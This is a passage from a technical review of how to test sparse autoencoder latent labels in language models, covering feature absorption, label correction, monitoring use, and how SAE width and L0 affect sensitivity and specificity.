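It makes sense to require the probe to be right, because a latent can't detect information that the model doesn't hold. The cosine threshold is only a rough filter. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so about one random direction in nine has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with any given direction. Most absorbing latents that the researchers found had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15. The test relies mainly on the ablation lead, and they say that any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 should work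 equally well.

By this measure, every SAE they tested had some absorption. These included hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and a smaller number they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs.

The absorption measurements for Gemma 2 2B stop at layer 17. At around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will give its answer. After that layer, removing a latent at the word's position has almost no effect, so the method would find no absorption in later layers even if it were common there.

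The absorption rate is probably too low in earlier layers, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. If two latents both carry the concept and removing either one lowers the score by 3, neither leads the other by the required 1.0, so the token isn't counted as absorption. A token also isn't counted if a main latent fires even weakly, which excludes the partial absorption in the toy model.

### Measuring partial and shared absorption by projection

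In *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted the measurement to include partial and shared absorption. Their version drops the ablation and measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes, so it works at every layer. They found that in some SAEs, most cases of absorption were partial, shared or both.

Let x be the model's activation and p the probe's direction, with length one. The product x · p is the amount of the concept in the activation, and latent i contributes fᵢ(dᵢ · p) to the reconstruction of it. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents, and A the total from all other latents whose contributions are positive. If M is smaller than x · p, the token's score is

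absorption score = A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is zero. The SAE's overall score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose x · p is 10 and the main latent fires weakly, contributing 2. Three other latents contribute 4, 1.5 and 0.5, so A is 6 and the score is 0.75. The original method would count no absorption here because the main latent fires. Karvonen and colleagues publish one minus the average score, so a higher value on their charts means less absorption.

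The new score has the opposite weakness, because it can add up accidental overlaps and count them as absorption. The formula allows for a minimum contribution and a minimum cosine similarity, but the default settings impose neither and don't limit the number of absorbing latents. Suppose the main latent contributes 9.5 of the 10, and 60 unrelated latents are also active. Thirty contribute +0.1 each and thirty contribute −0.1 each, so they cancel out. But A includes only the positive contributions, which total 3, so the score is 3/12.5, or 0.24.

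A blog post by kubadvorak, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, raises the same worry about the projection method. Requiring a minimum contribution from each absorbing latent would remove most of the accidental overlap. Chanin and colleagues include such a minimum in the projection method they propose.

Ablation also shows that the model uses the absorbing latent's component to answer, while projection shows only that the component is present. A sensitivity test depends mainly on whether the main latent is completely inactive, and Chanin and colleagues recommend keeping that requirement when judging a latent as a classifier.

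Small differences between SAEs on the benchmark deserve little weight. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited its metrics and found two unfit for use, neither of which measures absorption. The rest were noisier across repeated runs, and worse at distinguishing between SAEs, than researchers had assumed.

### From first letters to meanings

Most of what researchers know about absorption comes from first-letter spelling, as kubadvorak points out, and other work now relies on that one task. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026), for example, uses the absorption score to check whether individual latents still work after pruning removes half of a model's weights.

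The incentive should apply to any hierarchy. Karvonen and colleagues give as examples pigs and mammals, India and Asia, and red and colour. These are predictions, though, and hierarchies of meaning may behave differently from first letters. A token such as "short" starts with the same letter in every sentence. "Pig" usually implies "mammal", but not in "pig iron", and an article about pork prices may involve mammals only faintly. In the toy model, varying strengths and an occasional exception made absorption partial, so looser hierarchies of meaning may produce more weakened activations and fewer complete failures to activate.

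Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, provide some evidence from word lists. They studied 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and, for each concept, found the latent that fired least often while still covering at least 70% of the concept's tokens. They then compared lists such as weekdays and months with larger groups such as "time". If the SAE followed the human hierarchy, the latent for weekdays would fire only where the latent for time also fired. This condition failed in 60% of the comparisons, compared with 13% for random subsets of the group.

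So latents for meanings don't form a neat hierarchy either. But across all the kinds of concept in the study, the general concept's latent still covered the narrower concept in 78% to 98% of cases, so this result doesn't show that the general latents stop firing. The study also used single tokens without surrounding text, which leaves out most of what a topic latent would respond to.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied families of meanings such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as members. They use "absorption" for almost the reverse outcome, in which one shared direction replaces the separate latents for the members. Suppose k members are present at once, and each consists of the shared direction plus a component of its own with length α. If every active latent costs λ, then k separate latents cost λk and leave no error. One shared latent costs λ but leaves an error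 of α²k. The shared latent is cheaper when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

When only one member is present, the separate latent is always better, because both options use one latent and only the shared one leaves an error. This is usually the case for a word like "short", so the two accounts are consistent. The specific latent carries both its own component and the general one, which leaves nothing for the general latent to reconstruct.

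The evidence from real latents is mixed. In a preregistered test on 50 families in the small model Pythia-160M, the correlation was +0.41, although the researchers had predicted −0.6 or below. They traced the result to differences in family size. They then developed a measure based on decoder directions and settled its definition before testing it on new families, where the correlations were about −0.6 and −0.9 in two layers. This suggests that decoder directions reflect families of meaning, but it doesn't suggest that a latent for fruit fails to activate on "apple".

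A direct test would use the projection method with a probe for a concept such as "mammal". The tester would collect passages about many mammal species, find those where the general mammal latent doesn't activate, and check whether latents for particular species add the probe's direction instead. The tester would also check whether those latents add that direction in passages where "pig" or "bat" doesn't mean the animal.

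### Is absorption an error?

Absorption is arguably a sensible way to store a real hierarchy. The SAE loses no information, because an active "short" latent already implies that the word starts with S. On this view, the general latent works like a default that applies when no more specific latent does. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers could use absorption to discover hierarchies among a model's concepts, by searching for the mismatch it leaves between encoder and decoder directions.

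But the hierarchy alone doesn't determine where the gaps are. Chanin and colleagues found wide variation in which letters different SAEs absorb, although the words that start with each letter are the same for all of them. In the "short" experiment, the model needed the probe's direction to spell the word correctly, and that direction was the same one that works for other S words. So the general concept was present in its usual form, even though the latent labelled with it did not fire.

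Zhang and colleagues argue that absorption occurs between two concepts that overlap, rather than between a concept and a narrower one it contains. In one TopK SAE, latent 3477, the main latent for S, missed 682 test tokens, and latent 2108 absorbed 306 of them, including "stal", "stasis" and "STOR". Only 56% of latent 2108's tokens start with S. The rest have "st" elsewhere, as in "estanding" and "RestController", so the label "starts with st" would be too narrow. The main latent was also broader than its label, and responded roughly to an "s" near the start of a token.

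They report that none of 7,067 absorbing latents fired only where the main latent for its letter fired. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the main latent doesn't fire where absorption occurs, so no absorbing latent could have met that condition. About half of the tokens on which the absorbing latents fire don't start with the letter, which is more telling. Many of these latents respond to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause".

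This changes the explanation more than the result of a sensitivity test. The overlap account fits "st" better than a strict hierarchy does, because a latent that added the full "starts with S" direction to "estanding" would make the reconstruction worse. If the general concept is "s near the start", the addition does less harm. Either way, someone reading the label "starts with S" would expect the latent to fire on "stasis", and it doesn't. Whether that is an error depends on how the latent is used, since it matters for a monitor but not for the reconstruction.

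The answer is firmer for the toy model because its true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* also has known features, but on a larger scale. It places about two thirds of its artificial features in hierarchies, where a specific feature can occur only when the general feature above it does.

In real models, absorption explains only some of the misses. Zhang and colleagues found that absorbing latents accounted for 50% to 71% of the tokens that the main latents missed in the wider TopK SAEs with low L0, but only 19% across all 36 SAEs. Some sparse ReLU SAEs had no latent for a letter, and often no related latent fired in its place. In other cases, the model itself seemed to represent the letter weakly. Of 84 Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-" that the probe classified correctly but the main latent missed, only 1 was a case of absorption.

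## Deciding what a miss means and correcting the label

Low sensitivity can come from errors in the test, a label that is too broad or a gap in the SAE. A tester can tell these apart by reading the missed instances and checking for each cause in a fixed order. Errors in the test come first because a judge's mistakes can look like a pattern in the latent's misses.

In an invented example, a latent has the label "public transport". A judge finds 500 phrases about public transport in a corpus, such as "the night bus" and "a tram to the station". In 300 of them, the latent fires on at least one token. The tester reads and sorts the other 200.

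| Finding | Phrases | Misses left | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sorting | | 200 | 300/500 = 0.60 |
| The phrase isn't about public transport | 30 | 170 | 300/470 = 0.64 |
| The latent fires on a word beside the phrase | 20 | 150 | 320/470 = 0.68 |
| The phrase is about a ferry, which a narrower label would exclude | 90 | 60 | 320/380 = 0.84 |
| Another latent carries the concept | 40 | 20 | 320/380 = 0.84 |
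| No latent explains the miss | 20 | 20 | 320/380 = 0.84 |

The last two findings leave the sensitivity at 0.84, because those phrases fit even the narrower label and the latent still doesn't fire on them.

### Is it an instance, and did the latent nearly fire?

Suppose many of the 30 wrong phrases are about a computer's "data bus". A tester who skipped this check might conclude that the latent does not activate on public transport in technical writing.

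The hits need the same check. The tester removed 15% of the misses as errors by the judge. If 15% of the hits were also errors, removing those 45 would bring the sensitivity back to 255/425, or 0.60.

Sometimes a latent fails a test because the reference labels are wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences. It also fired on some sentences marked as grammatical in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, but many of these looked ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three language models differed from CoLA's label on about 25%. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did. The vote may sometimes be wrong too, since native speakers disagreed with only 13%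 of the labels when CoLA's creators checked the dataset.

The next check is whether the latent fired close to the phrase, for example on "was late" after "the night bus". The tester should choose the size of the window before looking, because a wide window produces hits by chance. If a latent fires on 0.1% of tokens at random, ten extra tokens per phrase would turn about two of the 170 misses into hits. If it fires on 2% of tokens, the same window would turn about 31 into hits, so 20 nearby firings would not be evidence that the latent responds to the phrase. The tester must also remove any nearby firing counted as a hit from the list of false alarms.

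The latent may also have come close to firing. Huang and colleagues explain that a latent in a TopK SAE can fail to fire because other latents outranked it or because its own score was zero or negative. If it was just below the cutoff, a small change of wording might have made it fire. This still counts as a miss, and a tester who changes the threshold to make the latent fire has to measure specificity again.

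### When narrowing the label is legitimate

After these checks, 150 misses remain, and 90 of them are about ferries. The latent didn't fire on any ferry phrase, so "public transport on land" describes it better than "public transport".

Kantamneni and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a latent described as responding to "mentions of living rooms". The latent identified English texts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one. The label should therefore mention English, though a tester would want to check the other languages separately, because the latent may still fire on some of them, only more weakly.

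Some labels are so broad that narrowing them amounts to replacing them. In *SAEExplainer*, one latent had the label "third-person singular verbs", but texts written from that label did not activate it. The latent responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

A tester can legitimately narrow a label if they can define the excluded subtype without referring to the latent, and if the new label holds up on fresh text. Fresh text is necessary because anyone who searches through enough subtypes will find one that the latent seems to miss. If the latent misses 32% of phrases at random, and the tester checks 50 subtypes with five phrases each, there is an 86% chance that at least one subtype will have four or five misses. Chance can't explain 90 misses out of 90 in this way, but the tester should still draw a new sample. If the latent fires on 84% of 200 new phrases about land transport, the 95%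 confidence interval for its firing rate is 78% to 88%.

The tester also has to count the hits that the new label excludes. Suppose the corpus had 120 ferry phrases instead of 90, and the latent fired on 30 of them. Excluding ferries would turn those 30 hits into false alarms. If the latent fired in 400 places altogether, its specificity would fall from 320/400, or 0.80, to 290/400, or 0.73.

Any latent can reach a sensitivity of 1 if its label excludes everything the latent misses. Suppose 40 of the remaining misses are about the London Underground and Amtrak, each of which has its own latent. The label "public transport on land, except the London Underground and Amtrak" would have a sensitivity of 320/340, or 0.94. Those exceptions might hold up on fresh text, but they don't predict whether the latent will fire on the Paris Métro. In contrast, "on land" predicts that the latent will miss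 hovercraft and water taxis, which may not have appeared in the tester's sample. Exceptions that predict nothing new belong in a note beside the label.

### When another latent fires, or none does

For the Underground and Amtrak phrases, the tester has to show that the other latents represent the general concept, for example with the projection method for detecting absorption. A latent that fires on these phrases could instead represent London or the United States.

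The last 20 misses have no such explanation. The latent may be unreliable even on text like its own activating examples, which Tian and colleagues' method can test without using the label. Alternatively, the SAE may have no latent for this part of the concept.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn that a silent latent does not mean the model lacks the information. They write that a search for a latent could also fail because of the choice of layer or the SAE's constraints, training data or encoder.

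To narrow this down, the tester can train a linear probe for land transport on other phrases and apply it to the 20 misses, first using the model's activations and then using the SAE's reconstruction of those activations.

| Probe on the model's activations | Probe on the reconstruction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The model doesn't represent the concept clearly at this layer and token |
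| Succeeds | Fails | The SAE has lost the information |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | A combination of latents carries the information |

The last row follows because a linear probe on the reconstruction is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of the latents' activations. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives an example of a concept without a latent of its own. A linear probe predicted errors in the reconstructed direction of a neutrino with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests for that property. This result rules out the first row of the table but doesn't show which of the other two applies.

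SAEs can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the features that make them up. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

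Rare parts of a concept are therefore the most likely to be missing. Chris Olah of Anthropic describes an SAE that found 13 million latents in Claude. Some were for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimates that a complete account would need at least a hundred times as many latents.

### When false alarms call for a wider label

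False alarms need similar checks. The tester first asks whether the concept is present after all, perhaps in earlier text that the judge didn't see, and then looks for a subject that the false alarms share.

Suppose the public transport latent fires in 400 places, of which 320 are hits, and 50 of its 80 false alarms are about taxis. Changing the label to "paid passenger transport on land" would cover both subjects and raise specificity from 0.80 to 370/400, or 0.93. But the wider label also covers every taxi phrase on which the latent didn't fire. If the corpus has 60 taxi phrases, sensitivity stays at 370/440, or 0.84. If it has 500, sensitivity falls to 370/880, or 0.42, and the label is too broad. To count the taxi phrases, the tester has to search the corpus without using the latent.

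If the 50 false alarms were about chess openings, no natural concept would cover both subjects, so the label would have to be "public transport on land, or chess openings". Oikarinen and colleagues accept compound labels such as "water OR river", and they call a label too specific if it names only one meaning of a polysemantic unit. A compound label is accurate, but the tester should state that the latent has two meanings. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) proposes labels made of separate components to handle such latents. It also tests labels on sentences close in meaning to the activating ones, which helps to expose components that are too broad.

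Other false alarms show that the latent responds to a cue that often accompanies the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar cues behind "reasoning" latents by inserting tokens into text and searching for counterexamples. If adding a word such as "therefore" to a shopping list made a latent fire, the label should name that word, because widening "reasoning" to include shopping lists would hide the mistake.

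Sometimes the label is wrong. In another of Kantamneni's datasets, the latent that best identified places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The remedy for an error like this is to write a new label from a better sample of the latent's firings.

### Testing several latents as one detector

When several latents divide a concept, a tester can treat them as one detector that misses an instance only if none of them fires. Two latents that each have a sensitivity of 0.5 have a joint sensitivity of 1 if they fire on different halves of the concept's instances, 0.75 if they fire independently, and 0.5 if they fire on the same instances.

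False alarms add up too. The next table continues the example, with the label "public transport on land" and its 380 phrases.

| Latents in the group | Hits | All firings | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent | 320 | 400 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| With the Underground and Amtrak latents | 360 | 475 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| With a latent for place names as well | 370 | 1,485 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

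The Underground and Amtrak latents add 40 hits and 35 false alarms, which is worthwhile for most purposes. The latent for place names adds ten hits and 1,000 false alarms. Adding a latent lowers the group's specificity whenever its new firings are less specific than the group's existing ones.

A classifier can reduce this drawback by giving each latent a weight. Kantamneni and colleagues selected the latents whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a concept, and trained a logistic regression on 16 or 128 of them. Classifiers with more latents generally did better on text like the training data. But on two datasets with altered test texts, using only the latent with the most relevant label, instead of all eight in a group, raised the AUC by 0.02 on one dataset and 0.05 on the other.

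The tester should choose the group of latents on one set of instances and measure its coverage on another. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, and each fires on a random 2% of transport phrases. About ten of them will fire on at least four of the 20 unexplained phrases by chance. Together, those ten would cover about 18 of the 20, and the tester might conclude that the SAE represents the missing part of the concept. The same ten would cover only about 18% of new phrases.

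Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this by choosing methods on validation data and reporting the results on separate test data. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead uses model-X knockoffs, which are artificial copies that imitate the latents' correlations but contain no extra information about the concept. A latent counts as a discovery only if it clearly does better than its copy, which limits the expected share of discoveries that are false.

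Even a good result on separate data doesn't show that training found meaningful latents. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some weights fixed at or kept close to random values. Latents selected from these SAEs to detect known concepts scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for latents from fully trained SAEs. One likely reason is that each SAE for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents, so some would fit almost any concept fairly well. A tester who claims that a group of latents represents a concept should therefore compare it with a group selected in the same way from a partly random SAE.

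### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the test and see how each correction changed the result. The report needs:

- the model, layer, SAE and latent number
- the original label, the final label and the reason for each change
- the unit of text, the firing threshold and any window for nearby firings
- the corpus, the base rate of the concept and the way the tester found instances
- the judge's error rates, measured on both hits and misses
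- specificity and sensitivity with confidence intervals, before and after the corrections
- the number of misses in each category, including those without an explanation
- the results for the final label on fresh text
- for a group of latents, how the tester selected them and on which data

In the transport example, the report should give 0.60 as the original result and describe 0.84 as provisional, because the tester used the same phrases to find the ferry exclusion. For the new label, it should quote the result from the fresh sample. It should also include a few of the unexplained misses in full, since another researcher may recognise a pattern in them.

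Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly grade the evidence for a latent's description. They consider selected activating examples weak evidence, and correct predictions on unseen texts with and without the concept moderate evidence. Stronger evidence comes from counterexamples and near misses, and from showing that the description doesn't fit similar latents equally well.

Even the strongest of these tests supports only a statement about when the latent fires on text like the test corpus. It doesn't show that the model uses the latent's direction, or that changing the latent would change the model's behaviour in the expected way. Lamsiyah and colleagues require separate evidence for each of the last two claims.

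### Exploration

Researchers who are looking for ideas can accept many misses. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that a researcher couldn't have named beforehand. For example, a researcher may want to know what makes people click on news headlines. The latents provide many candidates, and one may suggest "surprise". The researcher can then look for surprise in other headlines without relying on the latent.

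Specificity matters more in exploration, because a researcher who relies on a misleading label will pursue the wrong idea. Low sensitivity does less harm if the misses are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose 10% of popular headlines and 5% of unpopular ones express surprise, and the latent fires on half of those in each group. It then fires on 5% of popular headlines and 2.5% of unpopular ones, so the ratio is still two to one. But if the latent mainly misses popular headlines that express surprise, the difference could disappear. Exploration is therefore better for suggesting that a concept matters than for ruling one out.

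### Circuit analysis

In circuit analysis, researchers trace how parts of a model work together to produce an answer. They need an accurate label, which can be narrow, and they also need to know which other latents carry the concept. For example, a circuit drawn through the main transport latent would be wrong for a question about the London Underground.

They also need interventions, which can produce both false positives and false negatives. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which changing activations along one direction altered the model's answer by activating a route the model had not been using. Conversely, removing a latent the model does use may have no effect if another route carries the same information.

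Testing many latents by ablation can again produce chance findings. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera compares the model's behaviour with and without each latent and adds up the evidence one example at a time. The method limits the share of false discoveries across a large set of latents, and researchers can stop collecting examples at any point without making false positives more likely. It tests whether a latent is necessary for a behaviour, so the label still needs a separate test.

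### Monitoring

A monitor needs high sensitivity and enough specificity that, at the real base rate, people can check its alarms. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* considers a rule that shuts down an AI system if a "code error" latent fires too often. The latent also fires on many inputs that don't contain code errors, so the rule would cause needless shutdowns. A higher threshold would prevent some of them but miss real errors.

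For a monitor, the important comparison is with other detectors. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on latents with simple baselines, such as logistic regression on the model's activations, across 113 datasets. They tested whether someone who already had the baselines would gain anything by adding the latents. With plenty of balanced training data, the latent classifiers scored best in validation on 14 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. The latents didn't help on average when training data was scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, they also did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

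An apparent advantage for latents shrank when the baseline improved. Using only the last token of each text, the latents beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum activation over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When the baseline also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Peng and colleagues describe another comparison, covering 500 concepts, in which four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model directly, detected concepts better than latents did. They suggest one reason is that an SAE's reconstruction holds less information than the original activation. They also point to newer, more positive results for known concepts, especially where cost matters, so the comparison is worth repeating for each new monitor.

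In their 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and giving the probe and the sparse autoencoder the same number of labelled examples. Someone who has tested a latent already has most of what this requires. In the transport example, the tester could add some phrases about other subjects, train a probe on half of the labelled phrases, and compare it with the latent on the other half.

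## How sparsity and width change specificity and sensitivity

The result of a label test applies to one latent in one SAE. Researchers usually train many SAEs on the same layer, with different widths and L0s (the average number of latents that fire on a token), and several may have a latent that fits the label "French text". These latents can differ greatly in how much French they miss and how often they fire on other text, so test results from one SAE don't reliably predict the results from another.

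### How firing rates limit both measures

Part of the explanation is that the average firing rate equals L0, the sum of all the latents' firing rates, divided by the width. The Gemma Scope SAE that contains the "starts with S" latent has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, so its average latent fires on about one token in 280. The million-latent SAE that Tian and colleagues studied most closely has an L0 of 107, so its average latent fires on about one token in 10,000.

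As before, let π be a latent's firing rate and β the base rate of its labelled concept. Hits make up π × specificity of all tokens, and they also make up β × sensitivity, so

sensitivity / specificity = π / β

A latent that fires less often than its concept occurs must miss some instances, and one that fires more often must have false alarms. Lowering L0 therefore tends to cause misses, and raising it tends to cause false alarms. A change in L0 only has to change the average firing rate across latents, so a particular latent may be unaffected. Latents for common concepts are the most likely to be affected, because they have to fire far more often than the average latent.

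### L0 in the first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues found this trade-off in Gemma Scope SAEs with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. For each of the 26 letters, they took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to that of a trained probe, and measured how well it detected tokens that start with the letter. These latents tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

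The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. No SAE matched the probe. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an "optimal" L0 from these results because the results also vary by letter.

Feature splitting and absorption were both more frequent in the sparser SAEs, which helps to explain the misses at low L0.

### Width and the reliability of latents

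Absorption also increased with width in Chanin and colleagues' measurements. Tian and colleagues looked for a broader effect, using texts generated from each latent's activating examples. They tested 29 Gemma Scope SAEs with L0s from about 20 to 200, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled, from about 7% to 14%.

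At a given width, sensitivity was slightly higher when L0 was higher. In the paper, "sparsity" sometimes means L0, so the statement that sensitivity increases with sparsity means that sensitivity is higher when more latents fire. Chanin and colleagues use the word in the usual way, so their "higher sparsity" means a lower L0.

Wider SAEs have more rare latents, but this does not fully explain the decline, which remained when Tian and colleagues reweighted the latents so that every SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones. It also remained when they changed the cutoff for excluding latents that fail on their own shortened examples. Because of their filters, though, the averages cover only about half of the latents at a width of 65,000 and a fifth at a million. If the excluded latents are less reliable than the rest, the true decline is steeper.

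They then tested seven types of SAE from the SAEBench collection, with widths of 4,000 to 65,000. Sensitivity fell with width in all seven, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to scale better. The ranking of the types is much less certain. The paper's text ranks plain ReLU SAEs last on Gemma 2 2B, but its table of averages ranks them second, at 0.983. All seven averages are between 0.978 and 0.986.

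For a broad label, the loss of sensitivity can be much larger than these averages, because latents in a wider SAE also tend to cover narrower topics. Suppose a latent labelled "neuroscience" covers 40% of neuroscience text in a narrow SAE and fires on 93% of that text, so its sensitivity to the label is 0.37. If the closest latent in a wide SAE covers 10% and fires on 86% of it, its sensitivity is 0.09. Most of that drop comes from the narrower coverage.

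Karvonen and colleagues found that automatic interpretability scores generally rose with width for every type of SAE they tested, while absorption got worse for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. These scores depend mostly on specificity, so choosing an SAE by them may mean choosing one whose latents more often fail to fire on text that fits their labels. Undertraining could account for some of the absorption, because the researchers trained all widths on the same 500 million tokens, so each latent in a wide SAE had fewer firings to learn from.

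### Hedging in narrow SAEs

Making an SAE narrower can cause another problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When an SAE has too few latents to give each concept its own, a latent for one concept also takes on part of the direction of other concepts that tend to occur with it.

The cause is the reconstruction error. In one of their examples, an SAE has a single latent and the data contain two concepts with perpendicular directions p and c, where c never occurs without p. The input is p alone 30% of the time, p + c 10% of the time, and otherwise zero. If the latent's direction is tilted from p towards c by an angle θ, and the encoder and decoder share that direction, the average squared error is

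0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that points along p has an error of 0.10, because it leaves c out whenever c occurs. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when the latent is 17 degrees from p, in the direction 0.96p + 0.29c. Training therefore favours this mixed latent over one along p. A sparsity penalty doesn't help in this example, because c never occurs alone and so never makes the latent fire an extra time.

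Negatively correlated concepts cause the opposite error, a negative component. Suppose a latent for French poetry has an encoder direction that weights French poetry at 1, "France" at 0.3 and "Harry Potter" at −0.3, with an offset of −1. An article with "France" at strength 5 and no poetry gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the latent fires wrongly. French poetry at strength 2 gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the latent fires correctly. If the poem is also about Harry Potter, and that concept has strength 5, the sum is 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the latent misses the poem. Hedging can therefore lower both specificity and sensitivity.

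| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Gets worse as the SAE becomes | Wider | Narrower |
| Relation between the concepts | One implies the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Latents | Each concept has one | One concept has none |

*Feature Hedging* looks for hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing the training. If the old latents had contained parts of the new latents' concepts, their decoder directions should shift along the new latents' directions by more than chance. They did, most of all in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and some shift remained at 65,536, the largest width tested. In one case, a single added latent came to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that such links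 use.

### When L0 is too low

An SAE can be wide enough and still mix concepts if too few of its latents can fire on each input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature. At 18, it mixed some features but still had many correct latents, whereas at 5, every latent mixed features.

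Reconstruction error is misleading here. At an L0 of 5, the mixed SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, training moves an SAE away from the correct directions even if it starts with them. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong latents, whereas one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the features.

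Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it indirectly from the SAE's decoder directions. Latents that share pieces of the same concepts have more similar decoder directions, so the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of directions should be lowest near the right L0. This held in the artificial data. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and classifiers built on small groups of latents also worked best at about 200. For one Gemma layer, the similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0 above that. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the measure is therefore better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one.

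An L0 of 200 is well above the 25 to 100 from the first-letter test, but the two results come from different kinds of test. The first-letter test scores one latent on single tokens, so each false alarm counts in full. A classifier with 16 latents can use some of them to correct the others, so it can still work when some fire too often. The unit of text probably matters too. When Karvonen and colleagues averaged each latent's activation over a whole text and used only the best latent to classify it, plain ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best.

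An L0 can also suit some latents in an SAE but not others. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents in a BatchTopK SAE fired too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, performed better at high L0. A tester who compares two types of SAE at the same L0 may therefore be testing one near its best L0 and the other far from its own.

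### Matryoshka SAEs and what they cost

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-tested design for reducing absorption. Their latents form nested groups, for example the first 128, the first 512 and so on up to the full set, and training requires each group to reconstruct the model's activation by itself. General concepts tend to end up in the smallest groups, because representing them reduces the reconstruction error most often.

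This means that absorption increases the reconstruction error. Suppose the smallest group has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", and the activation on "short" is p + c, as in the earlier example. If the general latent fires, it reconstructs p and leaves a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the group's squared error is 2. In an ordinary SAE, the latent for "short" could reconstruct the missing p, but here it is outside the group.

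At L0s of about 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of eight SAEBench measures, including absorption and the detection of concepts with a single latent, but their reconstructions were less accurate than those of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Their advantage on these measures often disappeared above an L0 of 200.

Small groups also cause hedging, which is less visible. A group of 128 latents is in effect a very narrow SAE, so its latents take on parts of concepts that the group has no room for. Hedging adds a positive component of "short" to a latent for "starts with S", whereas absorption adds a negative one. Because the two errors have opposite signs, *Feature Hedging* balances them by giving the smaller groups less weight in training. In a model with four artificial features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave almost perfect latents.

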